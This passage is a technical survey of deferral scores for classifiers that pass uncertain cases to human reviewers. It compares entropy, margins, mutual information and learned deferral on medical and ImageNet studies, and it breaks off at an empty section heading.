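Toure and Stephens tested ten deferral scores on diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can cause blindness. They pooled 39,970 photographs from three public collections and sorted them into four grades. About 70% showed no retinopathy, 7% mild, 16% moderate and 6% severe. Moderate and severe cases require treatment, so these were the critical classes. The main model was a Bayesian network, in which each weight is a probability distribution instead of a single number. The network classified the 7,948 test images 30 times, drawing new weights and producing new class probabilities each time.

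The main measure was the critical miss rate, the share of kept critical images that the system labels as safe. Toure and Stephens plotted this rate against coverage and calculated the area under the curve, with a smaller area being better. They repeated the test with Monte Carlo dropout and with a five-member ensemble, but left some scores out of the ensemble test.

| Score | Bayesian network | Dropout | Five-member ensemble |
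|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum-probability score | 0.639 | 0.268 | Not tested |
| Predictive entropy | 0.604 | 0.249 | Not tested |
| Mutual information | 0.436 | 0.425 | 0.354 |
| Summed variance of the critical classes | 0.650 | 0.463 | 0.447 |
| Highest C_k of a critical class | 0.285 | 0.419 | 0.390 |
| CBEC | 0.416 | 0.197 | 0.223 |

With the Bayesian network, scoring by the highest C_k among the critical classes gave an area 35% smaller than mutual information did, and less than half as large as entropy or the maximum-probability score did. Raw variance did badly, as one would expect from the limit on the variance of rare classes, since the average probability of severe retinopathy was only about 0.06.

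These areas overstate how many patients the better scores would help. Without deferral, the network labelled 655 of the 1,777 critical test images as safe, a miss rate of 37%. Deferring a fifth of all images by the maximum-probability score raised the miss rate to 44%. This can happen because the miss rate is calculated only over the critical images that the system keeps. A score that sends many critical images to a human, including some the network would have recognised, can raise the miss rate even while fewer patients go untreated.

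The published figures for 80% coverage allow a comparison by number of patients:

| Score | Critical images kept | Critical miss rate | Missed by the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | About 1,029 | 40.1% | About 413 |
| Mutual information | 1,183 | 33.9% | About 401 |
| Highest C_k of a critical class | 1,293 | 30.2% | About 390 |

Every score defers the same number of images, about 1,590. C_k has a miss rate a quarter lower than entropy's, but it misses only about 6% fewer patients, a gap of 23 that is close to the uncertainty in the estimates. C_k also makes more errors of other kinds, and its accuracy on the kept images is 82.7%, compared with 84.2% for entropy. If a missed critical image counts 100 times as much as any other error, C_k is still about 5% better than entropy.

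Part of the problem is that C_k doesn't depend on the predicted class. The average C_k for the moderate grade was 0.017 among severe cases that the network recognised and 0.012 among those it labelled healthy. Adding the average for the severe grade raises the second figure only to 0.014. Deferring cases by their highest critical C_k therefore tends to defer a recognised severe case before a missed one. Expected cost does depend on the prediction, so it can be high for labelling a doubtful image healthy and low for referring it for treatment.

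The advantage also doesn't seem to depend on the C_k formula. In a footnote to their supplement, Toure and Stephens report merging the four grades into two groups, safe and critical, and computing ordinary mutual information. The area was 0.284, almost the same as the 0.285 for the best C_k score. They left this score out of the main comparison because it was outside their framework and sometimes produced invalid numbers when a group's probability was near 0 or 1. An operator can usually prevent this by treating 0 × ln 0 as zero. Merging classes with the same consequences is also easier to explain to a clinician than a ratio of variance to mean.

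The ranking changed sharply with dropout. CBEC came first, entropy second and the maximum-probability score third, while the highest critical C_k had an area of 0.419, close to mutual information's 0.425. At 80% coverage, entropy had the lowest miss rate, 29.4% compared with 31.6% for CBEC. Toure and Stephens attribute the decline of C_k to skewed probabilities. With dropout, only 22% of severe images had a skewness ratio below 0.3, compared with 63% in the Bayesian network. That can explain why C_k got worse, but not why the maximum-probability score, which involves no approximation, improved from 0.639 to 0.268. The two networks were also trained differently, so dropout may not be the only cause.

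The proposed explanation fits the five-member ensemble less well. At least 85% of the images in every grade had a skewness ratio below 0.3, and the sum of the C_k scores almost equalled the exact mutual information. Under the paper's guidance, the highest critical C_k should have been the right score. Yet its area was 0.390, worse than mutual information at 0.354 and far worse than CBEC at 0.223. A low skewness ratio shows that C_k is close to a class's share of mutual information, but that share may still be a poor reason to defer. CBEC was the most consistent of the proposed scores, coming first in two of the three tests, but it was well behind C_k in the Bayesian network.

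Toure and Stephens did not test the top-two margin or VGMU, so we can't tell from their study how either would have compared with scores that target the critical classes. They also left out expected cost, which is in theory the best score if the average probabilities are correct. For an image the network labels as safe, expected cost depends mainly on the combined average probability of the moderate and severe grades, so they could have tested it just by adding two probabilities the network had already produced.

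## Allowing for what the human reviewer gets right and wrong

The expected cost of a prediction measures how much harm it could do if the model acted on it, but not how much of that harm a reviewer would prevent. A reviewer who would make the same mistake as the model prevents none of it, but the organisation still pays for the review.

As before, every error costs 1 and a review costs c. Let a be the chance that the model's prediction is right and h the chance that the reviewer's answer would be right. Keeping the case has an expected cost of 1 − a, and deferring it has an expected cost of c + (1 − h). Deferral is therefore cheaper when

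h − a > c

The operator should defer when the reviewer's chance of being right, h, exceeds the model's by more than the review cost. If the reviewer never errs, h = 1 and this becomes Chow's rule. In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) prove that the rule is optimal for a small classifier that can pass images to a larger one. The same derivation applies when the second opinion comes from a person. If some errors are worse than others, the operator compares the expected losses of the two answers instead of their chances of being wrong.

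With a review cost of 0.05, the rule can reverse the usual order of two cases:

| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Model's chance of being right | 60% | 75% |
| Reviewer's chance of being right | 62% | 95% |
| Gain from a review | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Gain minus the review cost | −0.03 | 0.15 |

Only the second case is worth reviewing, but the maximum-probability score ranks the first case ahead of it for review. The margin and the entropy do the same if each prediction has a single rival class. Suppose there are 100 cases of each kind and time for 100 reviews. With no reviews, there are 65 errors. Deferring the 60% predictions leaves 63 errors, of which the reviewer makes 38. Deferring the 75% predictions leaves 45.

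Jitkrittum and colleagues show that ranking by the model's confidence is still optimal if it gives the same order as ranking by h − a. This can hold even when the reviewer is less accurate on harder cases, provided the reviewer's accuracy falls more slowly than the model's. Between the two cases in the table, the model's accuracy falls by 15 percentage points and the reviewer's by 33, so the order reverses.

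### Are look-alikes hard for people too?

A narrow margin often means that the model cannot separate two classes that look alike, and a reviewer looking at the same photograph may have the same difficulty. If the model is instead unsure because its training data had few examples of a condition, a specialist who has seen many may recognise it at once. Where both are true, deferring the cases with the narrowest margins first gives reviewers the cases they can help with least. Disagreement between ensemble members, including disagreement about unlikely classes, would then be useful even if their average were correct, because it would point to cases where h is high.

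There is reasonable evidence that people disagree about look-alikes. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) compared eight networks with human labels on two datasets. CIFAR-10H has labels from about 50 people for each CIFAR-10 test image, and FER+ has up to ten labels for each photograph of a face. When people disagreed about an animal, their two most common answers were often a similar pair, such as cat and dog or deer and horse.

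The networks' uncertainty matched human disagreement only loosely. Its rank correlation with the spread of human votes was 0.24 to 0.35 on CIFAR-10H and 0.41 to 0.55 on FER+, and was almost the same whether Singh and Pakrashi measured uncertainty by the top probability or the entropy. Many images that are hard for a model are therefore easy for people, but these correlations don't show which kind of model uncertainty identifies those images.

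Singh and Pakrashi are more worried about the reverse situation, in which all eight networks agree but people disagree. They call this a critical failure, and it happened on 50.4% of the CIFAR-10H images. For deferral, it mostly isn't a failure, because a reviewer would have had almost nothing to correct. Most of the networks were wrong on only 8 of those 5,044 images, and a single stray vote out of about 50 counted as disagreement among people.

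In a test on perceived emotions, *Characterizing Sources of Uncertainty to Proxy Calibration* (2019) found a correlation of 0.30 between aleatoric uncertainty and the chance that two annotators disagree. For epistemic uncertainty, which reflects the model's ignorance, the correlation was −0.03, indistinguishable from zero. Annotators apparently disagreed no more often about images the model had not learned to classify than about others. But 0.30 is a weak correlation, and annotators can agree and still be wrong.

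Clinicians also seem to think the distinction matters. In a survey reported in *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), 59.8% said that an ambiguous case and a case outside the model's knowledge needed fundamentally different reviews. For the ambiguous case, 71.0% wanted a summary of the competing options, compared with 36.9% for the case outside the model's knowledge. These preferences don't show that clinicians are right more often in one situation than in the other.

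That last step, from the type of uncertainty to the reviewer's accuracy, is still conjecture. Researchers could test it with the CIFAR-10H votes, because the share of people who chose the correct label for each image is an estimate of h. They could compare that share between images with a narrow margin and images on which the networks disagree.

The conjecture could also fail in practice. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, point out that an expert may have information the model lacks. A doctor who can examine the patient, as in the earlier example, may be able to settle a case that is ambiguous in the photograph. A disease that is rare in the training data may also be just as unfamiliar to the reviewer as to the model.

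### Estimating the reviewer's advantage

An operator applying the rule has to estimate h before the review. Mozannar and Sontag's approach, learned deferral, uses examples of the expert's past decisions to train a classifier together with a rule for deferring cases. Later methods often keep an existing classifier and train only the deferral rule, an approach called post-hoc deferral.

Jitkrittum and colleagues tested post-hoc deferral rules using a second classifier as the expert. In one experiment, the second classifier had trained on every dog image in ImageNet but on only a few per cent of the other images. Deferring when the first classifier had low confidence sent the second many images without dogs, which it got wrong. Deferring with a small network trained to predict when the second classifier would do better gave higher accuracy, especially when few images could be deferred. When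 the second classifier had trained on all the images, the learned rule had little advantage over confidence.

*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* reports another experiment that resembles the problem of look-alikes. The researchers gave random labels to the training images of up to 25 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, so neither classifier could learn those classes. Confidence-based deferral wasted reviews by sending images from these classes to the second classifier, while the learned rules could leave them with the first and defer others. According to the appendix, using low confidence to estimate the chance that the first classifier was wrong and the second right systematically overestimated that chance.

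The learned rules used the entropy, the ten highest probabilities and the predicted class together, so their gain doesn't show that the probabilities beyond the top two helped. In the dog experiment, the predicted class alone may explain most of the gain, because an image that the first classifier labels as a beagle is a good candidate for a dog specialist whatever the other probabilities are. An operator could get the same effect with a table of the reviewer's past accuracy for each predicted class.

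Such a table also needs less data. Jitkrittum and colleagues trained their rules on 5,000 or 10,000 held-out images, all labelled by the second classifier, and one rule still overfitted. Collecting that many answers from a specialist would be expensive. Learned deferral also assumes that the experts' behaviour doesn't change after training, as *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) acknowledges.

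Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, reduce the amount of data needed by comparing reviewers only on the classes in doubt. Their system uses conformal prediction, which returns a set of plausible classes that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set has one class, the system keeps the case. If the set contains cat and dog, for example, the system picks the reviewer who has been best at telling cats from dogs. On a collection of skin-lesion images, the method needed 840 labels per reviewer, while the learned methods used 8,000, though the reviewers in that test were simulated.

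This is a sensible way to choose between reviewers, but it can overstate h because it leaves out past cases in which the reviewer's answer fell outside the set. For example, if a reviewer often mistakes cats for foxes, those mistakes do not lower h when the set contains only cat and dog.

### Reweighting the class probabilities

Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, connect learned deferral to Chow's rule by adjusting each class's probability for how well the expert would do if that class were the true one:

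new p(y) ∝ p(y) e^(−L(y)/γ)

Here L(y) is the expert's loss if y is the true class, and γ sets the strength of the adjustment. The new probabilities are then rescaled to add up to one.

Suppose the model gives a mole a probability of 60% and a similar growth 40%, and γ is 0.5. A reviewer who can tell them apart has a loss of zero either way, so the probabilities stay the same and the case for deferral is strong. A reviewer who would call the lesion a mole regardless has a loss of 1 if it is the growth. The growth's probability then falls from 40% to 5.4%, or 8% after rescaling, which leaves little reason to defer. Soen and colleagues write that the adjusted rule defers cases that are "ambiguous in a way that favors the expert".

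Applied directly, the adjustment can give the expert too much credit. If the reviewer would call the same lesion a growth, that class rises from 40% to 83%, although the reviewer's answer still has only a 40% chance of being right. The score that Soen and colleagues actually train is more cautious. When every error costs the same, it estimates the ratio

(a + (1 − a)k) / (h + (1 − h)k), where k = e^(−1/γ)

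and the system defers when the ratio is at most e^(−c/γ). With γ = 0.5 and a review cost of 0.05, the cut-off is 0.905. The 60% prediction from the first table has a ratio of 0.974, so the model keeps it. The 75% prediction has a ratio of 0.819 and goes to the reviewer. Both decisions are correct.

However, the ratio and the difference can disagree near the cut-off. Raising the chance of a right answer from 10% to 14% passes the test, with a ratio of 0.865, even though the gain of four percentage points is less than the review cost of five. Raising it from 60% to 66% fails, with a ratio of 0.927, even though the gain of six points exceeds that cost.

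Soen and colleagues train the score on held-out cases that both the model and the expert have answered, but scoring a new case doesn't require the expert's answer. In their tests on CIFAR-100 and small medical images, all the methods did about equally well on clean data. When the data had noisy labels, rare classes or a specialised expert, their method was usually best or second best. The expert was again a neural network, so the tests give little evidence about human mistakes.

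Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, used five real radiologists' readings of 500 chest X-rays for five conditions. When testing each radiologist, they took the majority view of the other four as the truth. To calculate their score, they predict what the radiologist might say and how much each possible answer would improve the decision, then average the improvements. If no answer could change the decision, the score is zero, however much the radiologist knows.

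The table shows the gain per 100 images when the radiologist reviews ten of them. In the first column, the gain is the number of extra correct decisions. In the second, correctly identifying a disease counts five times as much as correctly ruling it out.

| Score | Equal rewards | Finding disease counts five times |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist's expected contribution | 8.8 | 10.0 |
| Distance from the decision threshold | 7.4 | 9.7 |
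| Entropy | 7.4 | 7.7 |
| Learned deferral | 2.9 | 9.5 |
| Random choice | 3.9 | 5.3 |

With equal rewards, predicting the radiologist's contribution corrected about a fifth more errors than the best score that ignored the radiologist. With unequal rewards, the advantage nearly disappeared once the other score took the rewards into account. A simple version of learned deferral did worse than random choice in the first column, which suggests that a method can have the reviewer's answers and still not learn to use them well. Each decision was also only about whether one condition was present, so there were no tail classes to ignore.

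### Learned deferral and uncertainty thresholds in glaucoma screening

In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) compared two learned methods with five uncertainty thresholds for detecting glaucoma. They used 101,442 photographs of the retina, about 3% of which showed glaucoma. For the images each system did not defer, they measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on healthy and diseased eyes.

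One learned method trained a single network with deferral as an extra class. The other was the two-stage design from *Incorporating Uncertainty in Learning to Defer Algorithms for Safe Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (2021), in which a second network receives an ensemble's predictions and uncertainties and decides whether to defer. On familiar images, both methods improved accuracy at first, but the gains stopped at deferral rates of around 15% and 40%. Small changes in the deferral cost also caused large changes in how many images they deferred.

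The two-stage method had learned a shortcut, mostly deferring images of eyes with glaucoma whether or not it would have classified them correctly. This used up reviews on diseased eyes that the model already recognised. The shortcut may harm patients less than the falling accuracy suggests, because accuracy is measured only on the images the model keeps, and a doctor would see the deferred ones.

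Accuracy rose as more images were deferred, as intended, with three of the uncertainty thresholds. One was based on how close the network's probability was to 50%. The other two used the variance between ten predictions, either from a Bayesian network or from SWAG, which samples network weights from a distribution fitted during training. Monte Carlo dropout also uses variance, but it made accuracy worse at every step, so measuring disagreement between predictions was not enough to ensure an improvement.

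Wundram and Baumgartner then blurred the test images or added noise. Blurring changed little. With noise, the two-stage method consistently deferred images it would have classified correctly, and only SWAG and the Bayesian network still worked as intended. On photographs from a different camera, none of the classifiers was accurate enough to make testing deferral worthwhile.

These results are a good reason to try a simple threshold before training a deferral rule. They don't show whether knowing about the reviewer would help, because both learned methods trained with a fixed penalty for deferring instead of a doctor's answers. They could learn where the model was likely to fail, but not where a doctor would do better.

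### Counting the reviewer's errors

Measuring accuracy only on kept cases can lead to choosing the wrong score. In the earlier example with 200 cases, the model's error rate is 32.5% without deferral. Deferring the 60% predictions reduces the error rate on the kept cases to 25%, while deferring the 75% predictions raises it to 40%. The first choice would therefore look better on a risk-coverage curve, even though it leaves 63 errors in total and the second leaves 45.

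Konuk, Welch and colleagues made this argument in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, presented at the medical-imaging conference MICCAI in 2024. They proposed plotting joint risk instead, which adds the errors doctors make on deferred cases to the errors the model makes on the cases it keeps. They tested the idea on ultrasound images of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients, with assessments by 66 doctors.

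The doctors made more errors on cases where the model was unsure, but they were still more accurate than the model on those cases. Every combination of model and doctors could outperform either alone. Deferring more cases improved the results up to a point, then made them worse. That point was about 5% of cases for one network and 40% for another, and it was higher for images from unfamiliar hospitals or devices.

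No uncertainty measure was clearly best, and an ordinary network without any special method was competitive. The test set for familiar images had only 278 patients, and Konuk and colleagues reported the measure with the lowest joint risk for each network, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated.

A system that defers some decisions doesn't always beat the model alone. In *System Switch* (2026), a fast model passed its least confident decisions to a slower one that was right 69% of the time. For the best-trained fast model, this worked better than deferring at random, but never better than letting the fast model make every decision. An operator should therefore compare a deferral system with the model alone as well as with random deferral.

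Konuk and colleagues combined the model's predictions with assessments doctors had made independently, which assumes doctors would decide the same way on a deferred case. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians, who chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians were right on 62% of the decisions where the model tended to be wrong. Seeing its wrong predictions reduced this to 50%.

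Clinicians regained part of the lost accuracy when those predictions were replaced with a message that the model was deferring to them. But they then failed to give needed treatment more often than they did without AI. An estimate of h from ordinary past work may therefore be too high for deferred cases, especially when a missed diagnosis is the worst error. A pilot in which reviewers know that the model has deferred would give a more realistic estimate.

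## Comparing scores on held-out cases

A classifier's probabilities are wrong in ways that vary from one network to the next, so a deferral score that works well for one network can be a poor choice for another. If the probabilities were correct and the operator knew how harmful each error was, the operator could calculate which score to use. Instead, the operator needs labelled cases to compare the scores. The comparison takes little computing because every score uses outputs the classifier has already produced.

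### Running the test

Every score should be tested on the same classifier. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, point out that a risk-coverage curve depends on the classifier as well as the score, so a new score tested on a new network may look better only because the network makes fewer errors. The operator runs the classifier on labelled cases not used in its training and computes every candidate score. For each score, the operator then removes cases one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, and records the error rate on the rest to produce a risk-coverage curve. If some errors do more harm than others, the curve should show the average harm instead, and if reviewers make mistakes, it should include those too. The scores should be compared at the coverage the system will use, which is 90% if reviewers have time for one case in ten.

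Held-out cases also should not be near-duplicates of training cases. Sharma (2026), in *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction*, trained networks to sort 7,200 brain MRI images into three types of tumour and no tumour. An early version split the images at random and reached an accuracy of 98.9%. But almost half of the images belonged to groups of near-duplicates, so the network had already seen close copies of many test images. The final version kept each group on one side of the split, and accuracy was about 96%. A deferral test on the first split would have had few errors to find, and those errors would have differed from the ones the network would make on new patients.

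Choosing a score, setting its threshold and estimating its error rate should each use different cases. An operator who tries six scores on the test cases and reports the best result will overstate how well that score works. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (Sadib, Mukit and colleagues, 2026) uses separate sets. In each of five rounds, it splits 5,000 ultrasound images into 3,000 for training, 400 for deciding when to stop training, 200 for calibration, 400 for setting thresholds and 1,000 for the final test.

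One score can beat another by luck, even in a fair test. Suppose a model makes 200 errors on 2,000 held-out cases. At 90% coverage, it still makes 90 of those errors when it defers by margin and 100 when it defers by entropy. If 80 of the remaining errors are the same, the gap of 10 comes from the 10 errors that remain only with the margin and the 20 that remain only with entropy. To estimate how much this gap could vary by chance, the operator can bootstrap it by drawing 2,000 cases at random from the original 2,000, allowing repeats, recalculating the gap, and doing this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the gaps would run from about −1 to 21, so the test would not show which score is better.

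Both scores have to be computed on the same resampled cases. If the operator resampled separately for each score, the range would be about −16 to 36, because chance variation in the number of errors drawn would no longer cancel out. When several images come from one patient, the operator should resample patients instead of images.

### When the curves cross

Suppose a classifier makes three errors on ten held-out cases. The errors are 1st, 2nd and 6th in line for deferral if the cases with the smallest margin go first, and 1st, 4th and 5th if those with the highest entropy go first. The table shows the error rate on the cases that are not deferred.

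| Cases deferred | Coverage | Margin | Entropy | Perfect hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 90% | 22.2% | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| 2 | 80% | 12.5% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 70% | 14.3% | 28.6% | 0% |
| 4 | 60% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 0% |
| 5 | 50% | 20% | 0% | 0% |

The margin is the better choice for an operator who can review two cases, because it leaves one error where entropy leaves two. If the operator can review five, entropy is better because it leaves no errors. The margin's error rate rises from 12.5% (one of eight unreviewed cases) to 20% (one of five) because the three extra reviews all go to correct predictions.

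Researchers often reduce each curve to one number, the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). With ten cases, it is the average of the ten error rates obtained by keeping one case, two cases and so on up to all ten. The AURC is 0.116 for the margin and 0.122 for entropy. Lower is better, so the margin scores better overall, but entropy is the better choice for the operator with time for five reviews. Cattelan and Silva also warn that AURC can mislead when curves cross. AURC also gives the error rate at 10% coverage as much weight as the one at 90%, although few organisations would build a system that defers nine cases out of ten.

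Excess AURC subtracts the area under an ordering made with perfect hindsight, here 0.065, which leaves 0.051 for the margin and 0.058 for entropy. Cattelan and Silva then divide by the excess AURC of a random order, whose expected AURC equals the classifier's overall error rate. On their normalised scale, 0 is perfect hindsight and 1 is random, and the margin gets 0.22 and entropy 0.25. For a fixed classifier and test set, neither adjustment changes which score does better, because each uses the same constants for both scores. The adjustments are useful for comparing results across classifiers with different error rates.

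Another variant, AUGRC, divides the number of errors among the kept cases by the total number of cases instead of the number kept, so it gives less weight to errors in the cases that would be deferred last. In the example, it is 0.09 for the margin and 0.10 for entropy.

### Why agreement between scores proves little

All of these measures require labels. A rank correlation between two scores can be calculated without them, but it is not a substitute, because two scores can agree closely and both be useless. For example, sorting photographs by file size in bytes and in kilobytes gives a perfect correlation, but that correlation provides no information about which predictions are wrong.

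High agreement between two scores doesn't guarantee that they are equally good. Suppose a classifier makes 20 errors on 1,000 cases. One score ranks all 20 first for deferral, while another ranks them last and leaves the other 980 in the same order. Spearman's correlation between the scores is 0.88, yet reviewing 20 cases removes every error under the first score and none under the second. Errors are usually a small share of the cases, so the correlation mostly reflects how the scores order correct predictions. The concentration measure AUCc has the same defect, since it is also computed without the labels.

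### Logits, probabilities and scale

Many comparisons test the margin between logits, which does not account for the total probability of the other classes. Suppose a classifier gives its top class 50% and each of 100 other classes 0.5%. The top two probabilities have a ratio of 100, so the logit margin is 4.6. For a prediction with 95% on one class and 5% on another, the ratio is 19 and the logit margin is 2.9. Deferring by the logit margin would therefore send the 95% prediction to a human before the 50% one. Deferring by the probability margin, which is 0.90 for the 95% prediction and 0.495 for the 50% one, would correctly send the 50% prediction first.

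That example assumes correct probabilities. If a network gives tail classes more probability than they deserve, ignoring them can be an advantage. The following two cases show what is at stake:

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 5, 4, 0, 0 | 5, 3, 3, 3 |
| Logit margin | 1 | 2 |
| Probability margin | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Top probability | 72.4% | 71.1% |
| Top probability after doubling every logit | 88.1% | 94.8% |

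Both margins defer case A first. The maximum-probability score defers case B first, because B's three rivals together have slightly more probability than A's. Doubling the logits doesn't change any predicted class, but it reduces the probability of B's rivals much more than that of A's, so the maximum-probability score then defers A first. Entropy also switches from deferring B first to deferring A first. Liang and colleagues prove that as the factor multiplying the logits grows, the rankings by maximum probability and entropy approach the ranking by logit margin.

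Rescaling the logits can improve or worsen the results of softmax-based scores, which some see as a reason to distrust them. Rescaling doesn't change how the logit margin ranks cases. But an operator with labelled cases can use temperature scaling to replace the scale the network learned with the one that best separates errors from correct predictions.

Normalising goes a step further, because it divides each case's logits by a number of their own. Cattelan and Silva first subtract the average logit and then divide by the p-norm:

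(|z₁|ᵖ + … + |z_C|ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 2, the norm is the ordinary length of the list of logits. Suppose one case has logits of 4, 1 and −5, and another has 2, −0.5 and −1.5. Their margins are 3 and 2.5, so the second case would be deferred first. Their lengths are about 6.5 and 2.5, and dividing each margin by its length gives 0.46 and 0.98, so the first case would now be deferred first. Dividing all logits by a common temperature could not reverse the order, because it scales every margin by the same factor.

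### What 84 ImageNet classifiers showed

Cattelan and Silva tested these scores in 2023 on 84 existing classifiers for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They used 5,000 labelled images for tuning and 45,000 for testing in each of ten random splits. The table gives the normalised AURC for two of the classifiers, before and after choosing the temperature that minimised AURC on the tuning images.

| Score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | After tuning | VGG16 | After tuning |
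|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 0.440 | 0.196 | 0.184 | 0.184 |
| Probability margin | 0.382 | 0.196 | 0.190 | 0.189 |
| Logit margin | 0.194 | 0.194 | 0.205 | 0.205 |
| Entropy | 0.597 | 0.194 | 0.197 | 0.184 |

On the untuned EfficientNet, the logit margin had a third of the area of entropy, and the probability margin also beat the maximum-probability score. Someone who tested only this network would conclude that the tail is harmful, but on VGG16, an older and less accurate network, the logit margin came last.

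In the tuned columns, one constant brought entropy and the maximum-probability score level with the logit margin on EfficientNet, so the earlier gap came from badly scaled probabilities, not from a general flaw in using every class. On VGG16, entropy and the maximum-probability score were slightly ahead of both margins after tuning. The lead over the probability margin was only 0.005, and Cattelan and Silva consider differences below 0.003 too small to see on a curve.

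Cattelan and Silva trace the problem to underconfidence, in which a network spreads too much probability over classes that are almost certainly wrong. In a related network, EfficientNet-B3, the classes ranked 100th or lower had a combined influence on the top probability twice that of the runner-up. After tuning, their combined influence was 0.5% of the runner-up's. Cattelan and Silva suspect that the underconfidence comes from training methods that use softened labels, such as label smoothing, which trains the network to assign slightly less than 100% to the right class.

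Tuning the confidence score could decide whether an operator can use the system. With the untuned maximum-probability score, EfficientNet-V2-XL never got below a 5% error rate, however many images it deferred. After Cattelan and Silva tuned the score, the network reached a 2% error rate while keeping 55% of the images.

Averaged across all 84 networks, the probability margin gained 0.020 over the untuned maximum-probability score and the logit margin gained 0.055, with any gain below 0.01 counted as zero. Untuned entropy didn't gain 0.01 or more on any network. With a tuned temperature, the maximum-probability score gained 0.058, the probability margin 0.056 and entropy 0.059. The largest gain, 0.069, came from normalising the logits and taking the highest one, a method that needed fewer than 500 labelled images for tuning.

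These averages leave out losses because they are calculated as if the operator goes back to the maximum-probability score whenever another score does worse. That is fair only for an operator who runs the test. On 26 of the 84 networks, the method with the largest average gain brought no worthwhile improvement. The study also included no ensembles, so it can't show whether disagreement between an ensemble's members would have helped.

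### Shifted images and the coverage that matters

Liang and colleagues reported in 2024 that the logit margin performed as well as or better than softmax scores when test data differed from training data. They did not test the probability margin. Their largest test used EVA, a network with 88.8% accuracy on ImageNet. The test data were 50,000 ordinary photographs, 950,000 corrupted copies, and 17,256 photographs of objects outside the 1,000 classes, which the network could not classify correctly.

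The published results include the average error rate over all coverages and over coverages up to 50%. Doubling the first figure and subtracting the second gives the average for coverages from 50% to 100%, where most deferral systems would operate.

| Score | Ordinary photographs, up to 50% | Ordinary photographs, above 50% | All images, up to 50% | All images, above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | 0.53% | 4.25% | 1.20% | 9.66% |
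| Maximum probability | 2.36% | 4.40% | 3.75% | 9.37% |
| Entropy | 3.13% | 4.95% | 5.10% | 10.12% |

Almost all of the logit margin's advantage came when humans would review more than half of the images. At coverages above 50%, where they would review fewer, it was slightly better than the maximum-probability score on ordinary photographs and slightly worse on the full mixture. When the test included ordinary photographs and unknown objects but no corrupted copies, the logit margin's error rate averaged about 20% in the same range, compared with just under 18% for entropy and the maximum-probability score. For an operator who reviews a tenth of the cases, the study is therefore weaker evidence for the logit margin than its overall averages suggest.

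In their other tests, too, the best score depended on coverage. On wildlife photographs that included new camera locations, entropy had the lowest average error rate of the three up to 10% coverage, at 1.34% against 1.84% for the logit margin. Up to 50% coverage, the logit margin did better, at 3.21% against 3.94%. On Amazon reviews with five sentiment classes, the logit margin was slightly better than entropy up to 10% coverage and slightly worse over the whole range.

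In a broader benchmark, *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024) compared 18 methods on 44 datasets. They also found no single best method, and most of the methods did not differ significantly. One of their ensemble scores was the entropy of the networks' outputs. Another was the average of the networks' top probabilities, which differs from the top probability of their average prediction. If two networks are each certain of a different class, the average of their top probabilities is 100%, while their average prediction gives each class 50%.

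### Confident errors in 2026

The maximum-probability score was still hard to beat when *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, October 2026) compared it with 18 other existing scores and a new one, CANARY. The comparison used five ImageNet networks, each under 77 test conditions. None of the existing scores was a top-two margin or plain entropy. The closest to entropy were Doctor, which is equivalent to one minus the sum of the squared class probabilities, and GEN, a variant of entropy. The table gives the excess AURC, multiplied by 1,000, for three of the networks.

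| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 58.2 | 61.4 | 87.5 |
| Doctor | 58.9 | 61.7 | 88.8 |
| GEN | 85.3 | 79.0 | 103.6 |
| CANARY | 57.8 | 56.9 | 78.0 |

Across the 385 combinations of network and condition, Doctor matched or beat the maximum-probability score in 64, and GEN did so in only 12. Adding information about how the remaining probability was divided rarely helped to find errors, as Chow's rule predicts when all errors are equally serious.

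CANARY matched or beat the maximum-probability score in 382 combinations by using the network's features, the several hundred or more numbers that the network computes from each image before the logits. CANARY removes the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary most. In the remaining directions, it measures the distance from the new image to its 100th nearest neighbour among correctly classified training images of the predicted class. A large distance suggests that the image is unusual for that class. CANARY then combines the distance with the top probability, using a weight tuned on held-out images.

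Two images with identical logits have the same margin, entropy and top probability. None of these scores can therefore separate a confident error from a correct prediction with the same logits, whether the score uses the top two classes or all of them.

The improvement was small for the networks whose top probabilities already ranked errors well. Shin and Kim showed this with two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their final training. The AUC for telling correct predictions from errors rose by 0.42 percentage points in the version with the weaker maximum-probability score and by 0.08 in the other. Cattelan and Silva had found that temperature tuning also helped some networks greatly and others hardly at all. Shin and Kim's baselines did not include a tuned temperature or normalised logits, so a much simpler correction might have achieved part of CANARY's gain on EfficientNet-B4.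 Artificial corruption also accounts for 75 of the 77 conditions in their averages.

### Brain tumours and thyroid nodules

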